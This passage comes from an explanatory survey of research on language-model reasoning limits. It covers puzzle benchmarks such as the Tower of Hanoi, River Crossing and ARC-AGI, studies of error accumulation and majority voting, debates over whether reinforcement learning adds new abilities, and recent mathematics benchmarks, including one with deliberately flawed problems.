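Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions and ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a boat for two, so not every reasoning model of the time failed at three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because two pairs can cross together, one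 pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone over without separating any actor from their agent. This method takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the pairs have to split up.

The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model. The models Apple tested solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed around 100 moves but consistently failed at River Crossing puzzles that needed around ten. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. Lawsen points out that in the Tower of Hanoi the next move follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a choice among many moves. Neither tested their explanation. Length does not explain the mistake in one published example with only two pairs, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected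 several legal plans for supposedly breaking the rule about agents and then accepted a plan that did break it.

Lawsen also objects that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, although the software also accepted longer ones. The prompt printed in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

### Slips or a lost plan

A model that made errors on 1% of its moves would make its first mistake at about move 100 on average, regardless of the number of disks. That fits the ten-disk results. Such a model would also sometimes go wrong sooner on a larger puzzle than on a smaller one, which Shojaee and colleagues regard as a sign of inconsistent reasoning.

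A constant error rate does not explain the results on the smaller puzzles, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. A model that solves 24 out of 25 five-disk puzzles makes about one mistake in 760 moves, and at that rate it would solve 71% of eight-disk puzzles. Claude's accuracy at eight disks was close to zero, so its error rate must have risen as the puzzle grew.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. At a setting called temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. DeepSeek-R1 did no better at this setting, failing every attempt at the eight-disk puzzle, compared with 18% success under random sampling. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so temperature zero does not remove all execution errors. And since every attempt at the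 eight-disk puzzle starts from the same prompt, a model at temperature zero should give the same answer each time. Its score can then only be 0% or 100%, and is effectively based on one attempt.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives some evidence that slips cause these failures. It tested models on only the first part of the ten-disk solution and varied how many moves they had to write. The disk labels were shuffled, so a memorized list of moves would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves rose, and the results fitted a formula in which small random errors accumulate. The good fit doesn't rule out other causes, but it shows that accuracy can collapse without a sudden breakdown in reasoning.

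Other evidence suggests that models also lose track of the plan. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the cause. But the recursive method starts from a full stack, and a model given a half-finished position has to work out how far the recursion has got. The detours in Manhattan were similar, because the route model had to continue from an unfamiliar path. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did even worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

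A list of moves alone often doesn't show whether the model picked a bad move or lost track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) uses an answer format that makes it possible to tell the two errors apart.

### Following a plan for hundreds of steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that the models Apple tested had the plan but failed to carry it out. To test execution separately, they designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers name one or more of the words, and the model must look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

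Rearranging the formula for compounding errors gives the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake, if its accuracy per step is p:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%.

Most of the open models Sinha and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on the first step. When they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on, which the formula does not account for.

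To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's answers in the record of earlier turns with wrong ones. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models became. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training on next-token prediction, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. Self-conditioning would help explain why models make more errors later in a long task.

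Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than likely continuations, and the record leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. For models without a reasoning mode, deleting older turns from the record helped. Asking models to recheck their totals had mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

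The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in one turn and still get the final sum right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and the other models managed no more than about six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If its errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step, which is the accuracy needed for a 90% chance of solving the puzzle with ten disks. The comparison is loose because a model can add numbers in any order, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position left by the one before. Sinha and colleagues also tested chains of matrix multiplications, where the order matters, and again found that models could do very little without written reasoning and much more with it.

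Less is known about how newer models do on Apple's puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, and argues that models still hit limits as problems grow. Both of those models have since been superseded. The best frontier models of October 2026 got all their 20-digit multiplications right, and doing one by hand takes nearly as many steps as solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. This suggests they could solve the ten-disk puzzle too, but whether they can do it by listing every move seems to be an open question.

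### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length, and made a separate request for every move. Each request contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model wrote the next move and the resulting position, and the software put both into the next request.

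No request contained the history of the game, so earlier text could not confuse the model. In preliminary tests, adding disks left the error rate per move about the same, whereas in Apple's results errors became more frequent on larger puzzles. This suggests that much of the increase Apple found came from having to keep the whole solution in one text.

Even one error in a thousand moves would make a perfect run of a million moves practically impossible. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it had k more votes than any other. Suppose that the right answer has probability p and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. The probability that the right answer wins is:

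pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This is because swapping the two answers in any sequence of votes that the right answer wins gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins. The winner has k more votes than the loser in both sequences, so the first is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. When p is 99.9%, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and requiring a lead of three raises that chance to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, which took more than three million requests, and the run contained no errors.

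Voting worked here because the model seldom repeated a mistake. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. A few moves in the full run were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle. The software also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

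Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting barely helped on their addition task. In one of their tests, the model had to add two numbers per turn without written reasoning. It could rarely do this, and voting doesn't help when the correct answer is seldom the most common one. The model also saw its earlier turns, so a wrong answer that won one vote could affect later votes.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied much of the solution themselves. They provided the strategy, made each step a single move, and designed the format for recording the position. They also knew every correct move in advance, which let them measure error rates and choose the model and the number of votes before the full run. The model had to apply a given rule to a given position. This resembles Mohsenvand's Sketchpad for multiplication, though Mohsenvand could check every view the model would ever receive, while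 twenty disks have about 3.5 billion possible positions. Meyerson and colleagues describe their result as a test of execution and leave the discovery of strategies to future work. In early experiments on multiplication, they had models propose and vote on ways to divide up the problem, and they call the results promising.

### Writing a program instead

A short recursive program can list all the moves for 20 disks in seconds on an ordinary computer. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy with answers under 5,000 tokens, but acknowledges he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

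Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so producing one reveals little about a model's ability to reason. This objection is fair, and Lawsen's test therefore cannot show that a model would find the method for an unfamiliar puzzle. They also ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. For this puzzle at least, a model can write the program without being able to carry out the steps reliably, because it needs to get only a few lines right and the computer then repeats the steps without error.

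Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program would solve the Tower of Hanoi, but they wanted to study how language models perform over very long tasks. Their method, as tested, needs small steps with a single right answer, and a programmer can often automate such steps. The method would be more useful where a step requires reading or judgement. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, choosing a flight involves comparing times, baggage rules and reviews. But several flights may be acceptable, and two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so the votes are harder to count. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another language model to decide which answers match.

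## Mathematics problems that need a new combination or a new strategy

A player who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi only has to keep applying it, but in harder mathematics problems the solver usually has to work out which method to use. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on such problems, at about the level of AIME, an American competition for strong school students. They wrote 40 templates in areas such as number theory, geometry and logic, and used software to generate problems and answers from them.

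### Three ways to go beyond the practice problems

Some of the test problems are harder instances of a familiar type. One practice problem is to count the rectangles inside a regular octagon, where every side of a rectangle must lie on a side or diagonal of the octagon. The rectangles can be counted one pair of perpendicular directions at a time, by listing the sides and diagonals that run in each direction and counting the ways to choose two from each list that meet to form a rectangle. The octagon's four pairs of directions give 11, 11, 9 and 9 rectangles, or 40 in total. The test problem is to do the same for a regular dodecagon, which has twelve sides. The method still works, but there are six pairs of directions with more lines in each, and the answer is 315.

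Other problems combine skills that the model practised separately. It might practise finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers, such as 21,385 and 2,961 (the answer is 329), and finding the roots of polynomials. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

Once the solver has factored both, the answer is the factor they share, x² + 1.

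In the remaining problems, the practised method becomes too long to be practical, and the solver needs a different one. One practice problem is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. The test problem is to count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases now grows with n, so it is easier to start from the 3ⁿ words that unlimited copies would allow. Only the three words that repeat a single letter n times use too many copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

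Subtracting the forbidden cases is a standard trick, and a model's pretraining data probably includes examples of it. So although these problems are new compared with the practice problems, the model may have been trained on similar ones before.

### Harder problems and repeated attempts

Sun and colleagues tested four reasoning models from early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) on 100 problems at each level of complexity. Accuracy started near 100% and fell towards zero as complexity rose. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, writes in a summary also called *OMEGA* (2025) that two or three additional steps could reduce accuracy from 80% to almost zero. A constant error rate per step would produce a much smaller drop. At that rate, a model that completes ten steps 80% of the time would complete thirteen about 75% of the time.

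The researchers examined DeepSeek-R1's incorrect answers to problems about finding the rank of a matrix, which has a standard step-by-step method. They used o4-mini to label each line of reasoning as a calculation, a guess about the answer or something else. The share of calculation fell from about 65% at the lowest level to under 40% at level 7, while guessing increased. The calculations were more often correct at the higher levels. If the labels are right, the model's errors came more from not following the method than from arithmetic mistakes.

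The models were given 32 attempts at each problem about distributing letters among containers, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was right (*pass@32*). They solved close to 100% of the problems at low complexity but none at level 6. Occasional slips cannot explain this, since a model with even a 5% chance of success per attempt would solve 81% of the problems within 32 attempts. Output length was probably not the obstacle either, because an efficient method for the published level 6 example needs to track only 36 intermediate states.

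### What reinforcement learning improved

Sun and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters on 1,000 practice problems for each test. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method, called GRPO, compares every answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

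Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

| Test | Effect on problems like those practised | Effect on the new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Harder instances | +38 points on average | +19 points on average |
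| Combined skills | Large gains, often to above 69% accuracy | Little or none in most cases, +15 points at best |
| New strategy | Large gains, such as +56 points on matrix rank | Mostly still near zero |

The gains on harder instances varied widely and did not continue indefinitely. Accuracy on logic-grid puzzles rose by 53 points at levels above those in training. On highest common factors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% after training on levels 1 to 4.

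Training could also make a model worse at finding a new strategy. The model solved 70% of the matrix-rank problems that called for an unfamiliar approach before training, but only 40% afterwards. Training had presumably strengthened the usual method so much that the model tried it even where it did not work. Only one case showed a noticeable gain, of ten points, and there the model was still using the old method and solving the variants simple enough for that method to work.

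### Does the training add abilities or make old ones more reliable?

These results fit a broader claim by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. Their evidence depends on pass@k with a large k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem:

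pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. In practice, researchers collect n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer.

The table shows what happened when Yue and colleagues trained another seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems. All figures are percentages.

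| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256, because it can make a model more likely to solve some problems and less likely to solve others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 100% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 50%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

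Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 when allowed up to 1,024 attempts. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained version solved only one that its starting model had not.

When k is large, lucky guesses can count as solutions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of them. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. They found valid reasoning from the base model on five of six problems (leaving out one ambiguous case) and from the trained model on four of six. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

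So the base models could solve many of these problems, but making a rare success reliable can still put new problems within reach. If a problem has ten parts and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 95% per part, it solves the whole problem about 60% of the time. This might look like a new ability to someone measuring only whole problems, even though the model has only become more reliable at parts it could already do.

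Yue and colleagues found that *distillation*, which trains a model on the reasoning in a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k for both small and large k.

### Learning a task the base model never solved

The clearest evidence against a fixed limit comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), a study with the same lead researcher as OMEGA. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language. In one type of problem, a program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

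A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters wrote no correct program in 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. After 12,800 failures, its average chance of success was very probably below one in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve the model, because no answer earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model was writing a few entirely correct programs. When they switched back to rewarding only correct programs, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly. The final model solved all the test problems.

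The recipe failed on a harder type of Manufactoria problem, where partial credit never led to a correct program. Practice on easier problems could replace partial credit if those problems involved recognizing other patterns in the tape, but problems that treated the tape as a number did not prepare the model for this task, even though they were about as difficult as the pattern problems.

Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising features such as gravity and moving walls separately, it solved 60% to 70% of problems for some new combinations of features, up from almost none before training. This is much better than the result for combined skills in OMEGA. The researchers suggest that a programmer can often combine two features by joining two pieces of code, whereas combining mathematical skills may take a new idea. The model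 still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different approach, such as finding a path that repeats perfectly.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much help a model needs before it can combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used string puzzles similar to the letter puzzles described earlier and concluded that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by composing old ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also found large gains on such puzzles. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of small algebra problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts only if the model had first trained on worked two-part chains. Without that training, the model did not improve at all, even though it could do each part separately. The paper acknowledges the tension with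 Yuan and colleagues' result.

A model can also gain new abilities while its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a fair number became solvable during training, while others that had been solvable no longer were. Some of the apparent gains may be luck. A problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so the base model might solve it in another 256. The paper's other experiment, which is less open to this objection, found that training only on the hardest group of problems raised overall pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

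*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes protecting solutions to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, so that training does not eliminate them. Its evidence covers one family of models and two mathematics tests. The newest sceptical paper, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), finds that reinforcement learning changed the answers models gave but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors. This supports Yue and colleagues for one kind of internal representation, though a model could learn a new strategy without changing how it represents those errors.

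Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, so Yue and colleagues are right about training that starts from a base model and rewards only correct final answers. But partial credit, easier related problems or a few worked examples of combining skills can lead the model to occasionally do something new, which further training can make reliable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that the right sequence of problems can take a model past its base model's limits. There is much less evidence that any of these methods teaches a model to abandon a familiar strategy for one it has not practised.

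### Research mathematics in 2026

The training experiments by Yue, Sun and their colleagues used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Frontier models have since solved far harder problems. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test maintained by the research organization Epoch AI, contains 50 research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

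The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026. Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so faulty questions may have lowered some of the earlier scores. But corrections can hardly explain most of a rise from 5% to nearly 98%. Models are less likely to have trained on the answers, because the problems were newly written and Epoch controlled their release. They may still have trained on similar problems or on the papers that contain the necessary methods.

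*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes interviews with mathematicians who had written hard problems for a similar test. One said that in 2025 a single specialized paper could be enough to produce a hard problem. As models improved at finding and using such papers, the writers increasingly had to combine ideas from several. They found it easiest to write problems that frontier models failed when the mathematics was missing from accessible papers or scattered across obscure ones. So even on new problems, a model's success seems to depend partly on how much of the relevant mathematics is in its training data.

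*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) goes further by taking its questions from mathematicians' unpublished research. Son and colleagues list it among the tests whose makers withhold problems or answers to prevent leaks. The question setters already know the answers from their own work, so they are well placed to judge a solution. A model's training data is very unlikely to include the exact result, though it may include everything needed to prove it.

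In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software checks every step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

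If the results are new, the model cannot have copied them from its training data, but the proofs may still rely on known techniques. Outside researchers cannot test the unreleased model on altered versions of the problems, which would help show how far its methods extend. A collection of finished manuscripts also does not show how often the model fails. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* illustrates why the failure rate matters. The mathematician Terence Tao described one model's proof of a problem posed by Paul Erdős as "rather different" from earlier proofs. But when he checked systematically across open Erdős problems, models had solved only 1% to 2%, mostly the easier ones. Those figures date from May 2026 at the latest, before GPT-6 Astra.

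### Problems that have no answer

SOOHAK, a test by Son and colleagues, has 340 hard problems and another 99 with a flaw, such as a contradiction or a missing assumption. The flawed problems were submissions that the organizers had rejected. To get credit on these, a model had to identify the flaw. Giving an answer counted as a failure, as did refusing without addressing the mathematics.

The researchers tested 11 models, with three attempts at each problem. The table shows six of them, in percent.

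| Model | Hard problems, average | Flawed problems, average | Flawed problems, at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30 | 41 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 43 | 62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 44 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 27 | 33 |
| GLM-5 | 10 | 49 | 74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 | 3 | 5 |

No model averaged even half on the flawed problems. Six of the 11 did identify more than half of the flaws at least once, so they could often find a flaw but did not do so reliably. GLM-5 was the best at this and one of the weaker models on the hard problems. (The low scores of some open models on the hard problems are partly a result of the selection, because most of those problems had to defeat a panel that included GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B before the organizers accepted them.)

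With more reasoning effort and a longer output limit, GPT-OSS-120B solved 30% of the hard problems at least once in three attempts, up from 19%. It did not get better at detecting flaws. Its score on the flawed problems went from 61% to 56%, a difference of five problems that could easily be chance.

An easier problem from the same project helps to explain how the two abilities can come apart. It asks for f(1), where f is a polynomial that satisfies two conditions for every x:

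f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x

f(f(x)) = 25x + 30

The first condition is enough to determine f. If the highest power in f were x² or higher, its coefficient would have to equal twice itself, so f must have the form ax + b. Matching the coefficients gives a = 5 and b = 5, so f(x) = 5x + 5 and f(1) = 10. The second condition also holds, since 5(5x + 5) + 5 = 25x + 30.

If the 30 is changed to 31, no polynomial satisfies both conditions, but the reasoning used for the original problem still gives 10. A solver, however good at algebra, would notice the contradiction only by checking the second condition, which was not needed to find the answer.

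Training may also discourage checking. If every practice problem has an answer and only that answer is rewarded, a model is never rewarded for objecting to a problem. Assuming an answer exists works perfectly in training, much as ignoring the second label did for some of the letter-puzzle models. Son and colleagues leave the cause to future work, but the wide range of scores suggests differences in training matter a good deal.

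The human teams recruited for comparison received no flawed problems, so it is unclear how often mathematicians would notice the flaws. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Training on flawed problems as well would be an obvious remedy, but it could teach a model to object too often. A fair test of that remedy would have to mix flawed problems with sound ones that look equally suspicious.

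## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games, built so that each task is new

A model that solves a research problem in mathematics may owe much of its success to the papers it trained on. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles on which such knowledge should help little. The set is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Two harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026.

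Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because enough practice, or enough help from programmers, can produce skill at almost anything. KataGo's skill at Go, for example, came from far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires a skill, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Such a test needs tasks that nobody has been able to practise.

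### Finding a rule from a few grids

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The table gives a small made-up example, with a digit for each colour, 0 for an empty cell and a slash between rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 300 / 007 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 307 |
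| Second example | 300 / 400 / 000 | 000 / 300 / 400 |
| Test | 060 / 000 / 280 | ? |

The rule that fits both examples is that coloured cells fall until something stops them. Moving every coloured cell down one row fits the second example but not the first, where the 3 moves down two. Moving every coloured cell to the bottom row doesn't fit the second, where the 3 stops on top of the 4. The answer is therefore 000 / 060 / 280. The colours 2, 6 and 8 do not occur in the examples, so a solver that had only noted what happens to 3s, 4s and 7s could not solve the puzzle.

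The real grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. The puzzles are meant to require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. People find them easy. Two people who tried the private test puzzles of version 1 scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

### Program search, test-time training and reasoning models

The first successful approach was *program search*. Software tries sequences of hand-written operations, such as "mirror the grid" or "recolour the largest object", until one sequence reproduces all the examples. With 100 operations there are a million sequences of three and ten billion of five, so an exhaustive search finds only short solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% this way.

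Language models did much worse at first, and four years of larger models and more training text hardly helped. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces.

Systems improved when they began to do more work on each new puzzle. In *test-time training*, software trains the model further on each puzzle's examples before it answers, so the model's parameters change from one puzzle to the next. For the puzzle above, the software could hide the second output, train the model to predict it, and make extra examples by swapping colours throughout the puzzle. Test-time training raised the best competition score to 53.5% in 2024.

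Reasoning models do the extra work in their chain of thought, without changing their parameters. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with computing costs limited to $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the model on the public practice puzzles.

| Date | System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Program search | About 20% | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
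| 2024 | Test-time training | 53.5% | |
| December 2024 | o3, within the $10,000 limit | 75.7% | |
| 2025 | NVARC, $0.20 per puzzle | | 24.0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

(The scores come from different private test sets, so small differences mean little.)

Version 2 appeared in March 2025. Its puzzles use the same kind of grid but need several rules, applied in sequence, and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won that year's competition with a four-billion-parameter model, software-generated practice puzzles, and test-time training. ARC Prize reports a cost of 20 cents per puzzle for NVARC's system.

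Other entrants combined program search with language models. In what ARC Prize calls a *refinement loop*, a system proposes a program, then repeatedly runs it on the examples and uses the result to revise it. One entrant, J. Berman, built a system that evolved programs written in ordinary language. Such feedback guides the search much better than trying every sequence of operations.

Claude Opus 5's scores, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, would have seemed far off in early 2025. But by the time it achieved them, the puzzles had become more familiar to models. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

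This can happen even if the private puzzles never leaked. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with software, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, some of them close to the ones in the test. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that frontier models had trained on this kind of data, whether or not anyone intended it. The colour names show that the model recognized the test, but they don't establish that it trained on such data, because it could have learned the convention from the public puzzles, which are all over the web.

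### Games without instructions

In version 3, released in March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

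ARC Prize worked to make each game new. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. The 25 public games are only for demonstration. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different from the public ones, and half of them are for testing commercial models.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the system takes:

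score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The human figure for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who finished it on their first encounter with the game. If that figure is 10 and the system takes 100 actions, the system earns 1% for that level. Credit for beating the human figure is capped. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels, the first accounts for one fifteenth of the total and the last for a third.

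Squaring makes low scores very low. A system that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using 3.7 times the human number of actions, would score 0.5%. Squaring also exaggerates later progress. A system that needs four times the human number of actions on every level scores about 6%, and halving its actions would raise that to 25%. momom2, a forum user, objects that there is no good reason to penalize inefficiency this heavily and that the score is most informative only near human level. ARC Prize squares because a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would otherwise still score 50%.

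ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. It had tested 414 candidate games and discarded those that too few people could solve. Alberto claims in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90%, but OpenAI later estimated from the official game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

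At launch, all the frontier models scored below 1%. The Decoder reported 0.37% for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while the April revision of the paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. But in a 2025 preview competition, a small network that learned which actions would change the picture scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It completed 18 levels by searching persistently, without learning what any game was about. These games were different from the ones the language models played, so the scores can't be compared directly.

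### What went wrong in 160 games

A few weeks or months after the launch, the foundation examined 160 runs by two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It wrote out a correct strategy for each game and had AI coding tools compare the models' recorded reasoning with it. A person then checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three kinds of error.

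In the most common kind of failure, the model saw what an action did but could not work out how the whole game worked. In one game, the player has to reproduce a picture shown in the top left corner by turning a paint bucket to the right position and then dipping it. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 knew that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero. The Manhattan route models had a similar weakness, because they learned many correct local rules that did not fit any single map.

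Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out a wall of bricks. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the model suggested in its notes that the object in the middle might be the ball. In other runs, the models tried to play Tetris, Pong or Frogger. A familiar game is a reasonable first guess that a person might also make, but the models kept acting on that guess after the game had failed to behave as expected.

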